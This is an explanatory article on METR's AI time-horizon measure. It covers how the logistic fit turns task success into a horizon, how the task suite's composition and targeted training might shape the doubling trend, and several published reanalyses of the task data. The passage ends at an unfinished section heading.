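# Do AI time-horizon trends measure general capability, or the choice of tasks and training?

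## How a time horizon is measured, and three explanations for its growth

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure on behalf of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The paper reported that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

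The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors searching the chart of that growth for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. People who read the chart disagree about why the line rises. AI systems may have become more capable across the board, developers may have trained them on tasks much like METR's, or METR's choice of tasks may account for some of the line's steepness. Much of that disagreement depends on details of how METR calculates the time horizon.

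### From timed humans to one number

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do them against the clock. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The original study by Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. METR excludes failed attempts because people often gave up or lacked the right expertise, and it did not want to count that as difficulty. Where nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, researchers estimated the length.

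AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Each system consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and shows it the results. In the original study, each system made about eight attempts at each task. A program scores every attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or fail, with the threshold set at human performance.

For each system separately, METR fits a curve of success against task length:

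p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, and t is the length of that task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameters h and β describe the system, and their fitted values are the ones that make the observed passes and fails most probable. β sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half, because the bracket is zero when t equals h and σ(0) is one half.

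For o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, the fitted h was about 39 minutes. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, such as the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If o1's 80% horizon was five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts that o1 succeeds on 80% of 8-minute tasks, 50% of 39-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take about three and a quarter hours.

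The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an AI system can work alone. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a system's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

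Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the leading models. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### Task families and the error bars

Many of METR's tasks come in families. One family consists of building crossword puzzles of various sizes, and a system that can build one can probably build the others. To keep large families from dominating, METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

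METR calculates the interval around each horizon with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws a random set of task families from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

So the interval covers chance variation in which tasks were drawn and in how the attempts turned out. It leaves out errors in the human times, which METR acknowledged in a March 2026 analysis of its own model, and it assumes that the logistic shape is correct. Resampling also cannot add kinds of task that the suite lacks, so a pool of software tasks yields only software tasks.

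Even with those omissions, the intervals are wide. They have typically extended a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models because a system that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

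### The tasks

METR's suite has three parts. The original version, TH1, held 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it to 228.

| Part | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
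| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 7 | 5 | About 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled word embeddings, recovering as much of its performance as possible |

METR needed SWAA's tasks, which take a few seconds, to place the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the chart, because those models could not complete any tasks in the other two parts. RE-Bench tasks are all the same length. The tasks between one minute and eight hours come from HCAST and are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nearly every leading model from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 has its horizon in that range, so the measured horizons depend heavily on which tasks HCAST happens to include at each length.

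Most of the suite is private. METR has published the statements and solutions of one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks, about 15% of the total, and has asked that nobody train on them.

The tasks also share features that ordinary work often lacks, which Kwa and colleagues list: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the AI system to conserve a scarce resource, few punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the system changes it. The instructions are meant to be complete, so that an outsider can start at once.

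### The trend

The horizon on the original suite rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. On TH1.1, which uses the old estimates for models before 2023, METR finds a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. But the faster figure is based on few models, and METR published it without an interval. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*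 (2026).

### Three explanations

A **composition effect** is a change in the measured horizon, or in its trend, that comes from which tasks are in the suite. It can arise because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. Suppose the two-to-four-hour tasks in a suite have quick, clear feedback, which suits current models. A new model that masters them will show a large jump in its measured horizon, when different tasks of the same length might have shown a modest one. The trend can also look too steep if the longest tasks are easier for AI systems than their human times suggest, because this raises the horizons of recent models but barely changes those of older models, which fail the tasks anyway. METR's March 2026 analysis ranks the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any choice of curve. The way METR selects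 tasks may add to the problem. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, says that the organisation mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two.

**Targeted training** is training on tasks of the same kind as those in the suite, whether or not the developer has METR in mind. It uses reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Every task in the original suite had a scoring program, and any task with one could be used for training. The same METR author concludes that a checkable test that doesn't overstate models' ability at all would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

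Kwa and colleagues had already suggested that reinforcement learning of this sort could explain the faster growth since 2024. They thought it more likely to keep growth fast than to slow it, but said it might be a one-time gain from easy improvements. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their time-horizon scores, which gives them a motive to raise those scores. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, argues that a developer could inflate its score without intending to. The extreme case is contamination, in which the suite's own tasks or solutions get into the training data.

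The remaining explanation is **general capability**, meaning ability that shows on many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not trained for. Some of the original evidence fits this explanation. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed attempts by cause, 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Noticing that an approach has failed and trying another is useful in almost any job.

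Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could also teach this, so the explanations can all be true at the same time. Training on checkable tasks may build habits that carry over to other work, and a test suite with many tasks that reward those habits will then exaggerate the gain. The useful question is how much of the growth each explanation accounts for. They imply different results for four kinds of evidence.

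| Evidence | If composition dominates | If targeted training dominates | If general capability dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks only | Horizons shift up or down with the tasks that remain | Little change, unless the public tasks leaked into training | Little change |
| A changed suite | Horizons and doubling times move with the mix | Growth holds on similar tasks and weakens on unfamiliar ones | Levels may move, but growth holds |
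| Other kinds of work | Growth rates differ, with no link to what developers train on | Fast growth where a program can check the result, slower elsewhere | Growth at similar rates, from different starting levels |
| Work that is hard to score | No clear prediction, since the suite has almost none | The gap to checkable work widens | Progress keeps pace, even if success rates are lower |

Private tasks are the weakest of these tests. They can expose contamination, but a model trained on thousands of similar coding problems should do as well on METR's hidden tasks as on its published ones. Testing other kinds of work can be more informative, depending on the work. Rapid growth in time horizons on mathematics would be weak evidence against targeted training, since programs can often check the answers and developers can train on them, but the same growth on legal advice or choosing a research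 direction would be much stronger evidence.

In both cases the rate of improvement matters more than the level of performance. If AI systems are gaining general capability, we would expect them to improve equally fast at coding and open-ended work, even if they are far worse at open-ended work.

### One system, the slope, and AI in general

Arguments about the chart often mix claims that need different evidence. One claim, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, is about a single system and is shaky. The estimate on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR's note on limitations says its author has no idea whether the true value is three and a half hours or six and a half. The estimate also depends on whom METR timed. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as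 long as its maintainers, and the success rates of AI systems fitted the contractors' times better, so a five-hour task here means one that takes a capable newcomer five hours.

The slope of the trend is more reliable than its level. If the suite happens to be easy, it is easy for every model, so all the points on the chart rise together and the slope stays the same. Small errors in the level also affect forecasts less than errors in the slope. Starting from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculate that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. That date would be 0.6 years later if the true starting horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

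This protection fails when errors grow or shrink with task length, because such errors change the slope of the trend line. A moderate change in slope is hardly noticeable over the full range from seconds to hours, but it might be over the last two years. Most of the longest tasks also have lengths that were estimated rather than timed, so the recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend.

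Even a precise horizon and a reliable growth rate would not establish what the trend implies about AI in general. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and it expects horizons across economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Critics go further. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work inside those companies are much shorter than the chart suggests.

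A model trained on tasks like METR's really does complete them, so barring contamination, its measured time horizon and the slope of the trend are both correct. But targeted training makes those results weaker evidence of how well the model would do work it wasn't trained to do.

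## How the fit turns accuracy into a horizon

Each point on METR's chart is a time horizon, calculated by fitting a logistic curve to a model's passes and fails on a set of tasks. The horizon depends almost entirely on the share of tasks the model passed, as the forum user shash42 demonstrated in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025). For each model, shash42 took the overall accuracy on HCAST and the lengths of the tasks, fixed the slope of the curve at 0.7, and solved for the horizon that would give that accuracy. The calculation ignored which tasks the model had passed, so a model that passed the long tasks and failed the short ones would get the same horizon as a model with equal accuracy that did the reverse. The resulting horizons still grew exponentially with release date.

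From this, shash42 concluded that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic fit. shash42 argued that a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend, particularly since METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. If so, there would be no growth to explain by general capability, targeted training or the choice of tasks.

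The observation about accuracy is sound, and a little algebra shows why. The conclusion about the trend needs more than that.

### What one more solved task is worth

METR's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of answers. Kwa and colleagues changed one thing: they took each task's difficulty from the time people need, so the fit has to estimate only the AI system's h and β. At the best h, the derivative of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed results) with respect to log h is zero, which gives

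Σ wᵢpᵢ = Σ wᵢSᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the share of attempts at task i that the system passed, pᵢ is the share the curve predicts, and wᵢ is the task's family weight. In other words, the predicted successes sum to the observed ones. With β fixed, h is the only number left to adjust, and only one value of h makes the two sums equal. Two models with the same weighted total therefore have the same horizon, whichever tasks they passed. (Rasch abilities, a common way of scoring tests, have the same property.)

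METR fits a separate slope β for each model, so the fit must also satisfy Σ wᵢpᵢ log tᵢ = Σ wᵢSᵢ log tᵢ. The lengths of the solved tasks then count too, but only through the sum on the right, and in practice they add little. In its March 2026 analysis, METR hid one task family at a time, fitted several kinds of curve to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, so estimating separate slopes added more noise than information.

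The same equation shows how much one result can change a horizon. Suppose task lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with ρ tasks per doubling of length. Doubling the horizon h shifts the curve one doubling to the right and raises the predicted number of solved tasks by ρ. One more solved task therefore shifts the curve by 1/ρ doublings, which multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/ρ).

The leading models of 2025 had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and shash42 counted 14 tasks in that range. The range spans two doublings, so ρ is 7 tasks per doubling. Solving one more task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/7), an increase of about 10%, and solving two more increases it by about 22%. For a model with a two-hour horizon, one more task adds about 12 minutes and two add about 26.

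This is an approximation, because the curve falls gradually and ρ is an average over a wide band of task lengths. For o1, predicted success falls from 80% to 20% over more than four and a half doublings of task length, and the tasks in that band account for only 60% of the effect. Family weights also reduce the effect of any task that has closely related tasks in the suite.

Each additional solved task raises the horizon more when the horizon is near the upper edge of the suite. Part of the fitted curve then lies beyond the longest task, so shifting the curve to the right adds fewer predicted successes. If p* is the predicted success rate on the longest tasks, one more solved task adds 1/(ρ(1 − p*)) doublings. When the horizon equals the length of the longest tasks, p* is one half, and each solved task moves the horizon twice as far as it would in the middle of an evenly spread suite. Claude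 Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and the suite had no task longer than 30 hours. This puts p* at about 0.37, so each extra success moved the model's horizon about 1.6 times as far as it would have in the middle of an evenly spread suite.

### From percentages to hours

A second example shows how small differences in accuracy become large differences in horizon. According to a comment under *How to game the METR plot*, o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. If a suite's task lengths were spread evenly in log time from one second to 16 hours (57,600 seconds), they would span 15.8 doublings, and each doubling would hold 6.3% of the tasks. A model that passed 75% of the tasks would have a horizon about 0.75 × 15.8 = 11.9 doublings above one second. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't require fitting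 a curve, because in an evenly spread suite the task length at the 75th percentile is almost the same as that model's fitted horizon.

The table compares the horizons from this imaginary suite with those METR (2026) reported for its original and enlarged suites. The figures in brackets are ratios to o3's horizon.

| Model | Accuracy | Evenly spread suite | Reported on TH1 | Reported on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
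| o3 | 66% | 23 min (1) | 94 min (1) | 121 min (1) |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 36 min (1.5) | 138 min (1.5) | 214 min (1.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 62 min (2.7) | 289 min (3.1) | 320 min (2.6) |

The ratios calculated from only three percentages and the range of task lengths are close to the reported ones. But the absolute horizon is far too low, at about one hour for Claude Opus 4.5, where METR found about five.

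The gap arises partly because the real suite's tasks are not spread evenly by length. Tasks under a minute make up about a quarter of METR's total score, while an even spread would put 37% of the tasks there. A model that can do everything up to one minute and nothing longer would score 25%, which corresponds to a horizon of 15 seconds on the imaginary suite. Correcting for this and spreading the remaining tasks evenly from one minute to 16 hours raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 1.6 hours. The rest of the gap depends on how the longer tasks are distributed. The same correction lowers the ratio between Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 from 2.7 to 2.3, so the close match in the table is partly luck.

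The number of tasks at each length and the difficulty of those tasks for AI systems affect the trend in different ways. Where tasks are sparse, each result moves the horizon further, which makes the estimate noisier but not higher or lower on average. If a model can do half of all two-hour tasks and the fitted curve has the right shape, the fit puts its horizon near two hours whether the suite has five such tasks or five hundred.

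The slope of the trend can be biased by how quickly tasks get harder for AI as they get longer. Suppose that in one suite, doubling the human time adds only as much difficulty as 0.8 of a doubling does on ordinary tasks. An improvement that doubles a model's horizon on ordinary tasks will then multiply its horizon on this suite by 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, so a doubling time of 200 days on ordinary tasks will appear as 160 days. Adding hundreds more tasks of the same kind would make the 160-day estimate more precise without correcting it. METR's shortage of long tasks therefore mostly adds noise to the trend, but the kind of long tasks it has could bias the slope.

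### Could the trend have failed?

A METR staff member, commenting in a personal capacity on shash42's post, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line relating success to the log of task length. Some of the fits were very bad and the error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially. But shash42 replied that a straight line and a logistic curve are not very different over most of their range.

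Another commenter had estimated the horizon without assuming any overall shape for the curve. They used local linear regression, which estimates the success rate at each length mainly from tasks of similar length. From a fine grid of lengths, they kept those at which a 50% success rate was consistent with the data, and took the median as the horizon. The uncertainty was somewhat wider than METR's, because tasks far from the horizon no longer helped to locate it, but the trend was much the same. After seeing this, shash42 leaned towards thinking that the logistic fit did not matter.

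METR later tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, including several with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, the horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5. Horizons on the same suite grew about 200-fold from the original GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, far more than any choice of curve could produce.

The METR staff member traced the exponential trend to two facts: the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Of these, METR chose only the spread of task lengths. At 6.3 percentage points per doubling, a doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a gain of about 11 points a year, and one of 89 days to about 26 points. If models had instead gained 11 points in one year, 5 in the next and 2 in the year after, the same fit would have shown horizons growing by factors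 of 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2, and the line on METR's chart would have bent.

Whether an additional solved task continues the trend depends on when a model solves it, as one commenter objected. When shash42 asked what would have broken the trend, the answer that came to mind was months without any gain in accuracy. That could have happened, so the trend is not a tautology. But the logistic fit does guarantee that steady gains in accuracy will appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

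For a horizon to mean anything, models must also fail long tasks more often than short ones. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across models falls by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of task length, and that length explains 83% of the variation in success rate between tasks (R² = 0.83). The critique suggested that this good fit was due to SWAA's very short tasks. A commenter who reran the regression without them found almost the same decline, 7.6 points per doubling, but an R² of only 0.51.

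One of the suite's developers replied that narrowing the range of task lengths always lowers R². If every task took 47 minutes, length could not explain any of the differences between tasks, and R² would be zero even if length affected success. This is correct, so the unchanged slope is better evidence than R² that longer tasks are harder. But among tasks longer than a minute, about half of the variation in success is not explained by length, so a composition effect could still be large.

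By the end of the exchange, shash42 expected the trend to be exponential under any reasonable fit and thought the riskier problem was that the task topics match AI developers' priorities. The fit cannot resolve this worry about targeted training, because an extra 10 points of accuracy raises the horizon equally whether it comes from general capability or from practice on similar tasks.

### The choice of axis

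The logarithm is harder to defend than the logistic curve. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI progress looks exponential because results are expressed in hours. To say that progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius for temperature, where equal steps always stand for equal amounts. Lewis argues that nobody has one for AI capability.

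Lewis plots METR's results as the share of tasks solved and gets a roughly straight line until about 2024, then a steeper straight line. When that share is converted to hours, the horizon doubles about every 6 points, close to the 6.3 points in the imaginary suite above. Both charts use the same results and rank the models in almost the same order, but progress looks steady when plotted as a share and explosive when plotted in hours. METR's data doesn't show which chart gives the true size of each advance.

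Lewis illustrates why hours may be the wrong unit by taking them literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that single update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis admits that the example is a little unfair. Claude Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and measured by 80% horizons, the update was only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But any quantity that keeps doubling will produce such comparisons, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. Assuming that horizons on real work are, for example, ten times shorter doesn't help, since dividing every horizon by ten leaves the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged.

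Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from how long people take on tasks, because the time someone needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. Research on how long people take to answer test questions is consistent with this. The times are roughly lognormal, and more able people are faster by a constant factor. METR's maintainers finished tasks on their own code several times faster than outside contractors did, yet few would call them several times more capable. If human time works like this, a model that improves by equal steps in ability will have an exponentially growing horizon.

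Someone who helped build METR's suite had answered a similar objection in a comment on *How to game the METR plot*. The commenter argued that time grows exponentially with complexity because complex tasks break down into several simpler ones. A shopping trip, for example, consists of driving to the shop, buying the food and driving home. An AI system with twice the horizon also need not feel twice as useful. Its user intervenes half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more code to understand and the failures are more complicated. The commenter guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work by a factor of only about 1.2 on tasks much longer than the system's horizon.

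This reply defends the horizon as a measure of task length, but it concedes much of what Lewis says about capability. We need no theory of intelligence to say that AI systems complete METR-style tasks twice as long as they did some months ago, and employers pay for hours of skilled work. To conclude from this that "AI is getting exponentially more capable", we must assume that capability is proportional to hours, and the chart gives no evidence for that. Lewis allows that the assumption could be true, since our intuitions about ability might be logarithmic, as our perception of loudness roughly is.

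The objection also makes it harder to compare fields. If an extra hour of human time adds more difficulty in law than in programming, a model that improves equally at both will have a longer doubling time in law. A moderate difference in doubling times between two fields is therefore weak evidence of targeted training, although a very large difference would be hard to explain this way.

Lewis also offers an explanation for the faster growth since 2024. The relationship between score and log horizon bends at a score of about 25%, where the tasks change from SWAA's to HCAST's. An HCAST task resembles a long chain of SWAA-sized steps, so a small gain in reliability on each step has a much larger effect on the whole task. Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5% adds half a point on a one-step task, but it raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%. Scores could therefore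 have risen faster once models moved on to HCAST, even if the models were improving at a constant rate.

The dates match this only loosely. METR puts the horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 5.4 minutes on the old suite and 3.5 minutes on the new one, both well beyond where SWAA ends. Growth since 2024 has still been faster than growth since 2023. The join between the two sets of tasks may have contributed to the acceleration, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

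### Why perfect scores on easy tasks lower the horizon

The fit can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. In its March 2026 analysis, METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

If the slope β were fixed, extra successes would raise the total and therefore the horizon h. The horizon falls here because β changes too. A logistic curve that drops steeply around 12 hours predicts near-certain success on tasks of a few minutes, so failing one of them greatly reduces the likelihood that the fit maximises. A failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the predicted success rate was 99.9%, compared with 3.0 if it was 95%. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a flatter curve fits those failures better.

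Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success rate on tasks shorter than the horizon and raises it on longer ones. In a suite with plenty of tasks on both sides, the two changes roughly cancel and h stays where it is. But METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, only 1.3 doublings above a 12-hour horizon, so there are too few longer tasks to offset the lower predictions on shorter ones. The predicted total must still equal the observed total, so h must rise. Removing the failures on easy tasks makes the curve steeper and lowers h.

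We can roughly separate the two effects by assuming that the tasks are spread evenly in log time up to 30 hours. The steeper slope alone would cut the horizon from 12 hours to about 7, and the extra successes would then raise it to 9. If the slope had stayed the same, the extra successes would have raised the horizon to about 17 hours.

Lewis attributes this to fitting one curve to both SWAA and HCAST tasks. If success falls gradually with length among SWAA tasks and steeply among HCAST tasks, a single curve can't fit both well, and perfect scores on the short tasks let it follow the HCAST results more closely. Dropping the SWAA tasks altogether should have the same effect, but when METR did so in another check, the horizons changed by less than 10%, which is evidence against this being the main cause. Failures on HCAST tasks of between one and 15 minutes are a more likely cause.

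A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until March 2026 the fit included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. According to METR, this tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, by up to 20% for recent models, so it also made the trend slightly too steep.

METR has corrected the mistake, but the fit is still sensitive to results on easy tasks. Changing the short-task results made a substantial difference only for Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the edge of the suite. Reasonable alternative curves, such as one that allows for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% cut is about 0.6 of a doubling, or two to four months of progress at the rates METR has reported. Because the cut falls mainly on the newest models, it would lower the growth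 rate measured since 2024 more than it would lower the rate measured since 2019.

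## Reanalyses of the published task data

METR publishes its task lengths and the results of models' attempts, so anyone can test how the trend changes when they drop some tasks, reweight them or fit a different statistical model. METR staff and several outsiders have done so. These reanalyses change the horizons of individual models considerably, especially the newest ones, but barely change the doubling time since 2019. The doubling time over the last two or three years is less robust, and most claims that progress is accelerating depend on it.

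### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, which can distort a single model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest-scoring model when METR first published the trend. It solved about 60% (±15 points) of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of the six that take two to four hours. METR's fit gave it a horizon of 59 minutes, even though it solved more than half of the tasks just above that length. A logistic curve can't stay above 50% up to two hours and then drop straight to zero, so the six failures pulled the curve below the observed success rates on the shorter tasks.

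shash42, who wrote the critique, says most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests, in which the solver breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. shash42 suspects Anthropic had been cautious about teaching its models a skill that attackers could misuse. This is a guess, but nobody can separate the effect of task length from the effect of topic with only six tasks, mostly on one topic.

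The effect on the horizon is moderate. With seven tasks per doubling of length, solving three of the six would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from 59 minutes to roughly 79 (59 × 2^(3/7)). The difference equals about three months of progress at the long-run rate. That is enough to change the ranking of models released within a few months of each other, but it is barely visible on a chart where the horizon has grown more than 3,000-fold.

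Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same problem in the other direction. Its horizon was about four and a half months ahead of the trend. A commenter on shash42's post compared its success rates by eye with those of earlier Claude models, one band of task lengths at a time. It was about a month ahead on tasks of two to four hours, on trend on tasks of four to eight hours, and about three months ahead on tasks of eight to 16 hours. The commenter concluded that the model was one or two months ahead overall and that the rest of its measured lead came from the curve fitting.

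Some of this error cancels when we compare models, because they tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results, so an unusually hard batch of tasks lowers the score of every model that attempts it. But a hard batch of two-hour tasks lowers scores much more for models that should be able to do tasks of that length than for models that couldn't do them anyway. The 14 tasks therefore affect the trend within 2025 much more than the trend since 2019.

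### Dropping tasks from the suite

Without SWAA's very short tasks, task length predicts success less well, but success falls with length at nearly the same rate, and the horizons of recent models barely change. Removing the family weights changes those horizons by less than 10%, according to METR's March 2026 analysis.

The trend changes somewhat more. Without SWAA, the models before GPT-4 pass nothing and have no horizon, so only models from 2023 onwards remain. For these models, Kwa and colleagues found growth about 20% faster than on the full suite since 2019, which would shorten a doubling time of 207 days to about 170. Part of this difference may come from a real acceleration in the later period rather than from removing SWAA. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, describes the error bars without SWAA as "super wide".

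The writer of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, who had written one of the tasks, refitted the trend on 32 HCAST tasks that METR classed as fully private. One of the METR paper's authors replied under the post that going from 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3. Without SWAA, the trend also covers only two years of models instead of six, which makes the slope three times less certain. Together these widen the error bars about 6.9-fold. When the same author fitted the 2024–2025 trend to the 32 tasks, the 80% interval for when AI systems reach a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. A different doubling time from a subset this small is weak evidence that task composition affects the trend, because the subset would be compatible with almost any doubling time.

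The contributor also distrusted the task lengths that METR had estimated rather than timed, and gave their own task as an example. Nobody had completed it under METR's timing conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

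Removing every task with an estimated length barely changed the results. The long-run trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030, and the trend since GPT-4o (May 2024) still reached them before 2028. The contributor suggested that METR may have been good at correcting its estimates, or that most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that every model failed them. A model with a horizon under an hour will fail both a 10-hour task and an 18-hour task, so mistaking one for the other hardly affects its curve.

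If the second explanation is right, the result won't hold for later models. When the contributor ran this check, the best horizons were under two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has since reached about 12 hours, where a wrong task length matters. METR also now relies on estimates for a larger share of its task lengths, 29% in TH1.1 compared with about one in eight (21 tasks) in the original suite.

### Random errors in task length

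METR's March 2026 analysis, by Alexander Barry, estimated the likely error in the task lengths. He compared different people's times on the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error. If three people finish a task, the geometric mean of their times should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time.

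Errors like these make some tasks look longer than they are and others shorter, but they don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded lengths, which are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated. A model that solves a task listed at 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours, even if the task takes eight. Random error also weakens the measured relationship between length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. Near the suite's longest tasks, a flatter curve raises the 50% horizon.

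Barry tried two corrections, the simpler of which was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15% and those of older models by less. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overstated task lengths can't explain the high results.

The other correction was SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). Barry added further random errors to the task lengths and refitted the horizons on 200 altered datasets at each level of added error. He then extrapolated the trend back to estimate the horizons with no error in the task lengths. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate fell 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

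This depends on extrapolating into a region with no data, and the simulations varied widely. Doubling the existing error sometimes left Claude Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry could not rule out any true correction from zero to 60%. The correction does bring the results of different methods closer together. Before it, the choice of curve alone could change the model's horizon by a factor of 1.5. After it, the four curves that still gave a usable answer put the horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

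The correction did not substantially change the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it lowers only the end of the trend line. At 89 days per doubling, two years contain about 8.2 doublings, and a 36% cut to the last model's horizon removes 0.64 of a doubling. Measured from the first model to the last, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 97. This is a rough upper limit, because a line fitted through all the models would usually move less. Random error could therefore account for a large part of the newest model's horizon, but only a small part of the growth since 2024.

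### Why tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard

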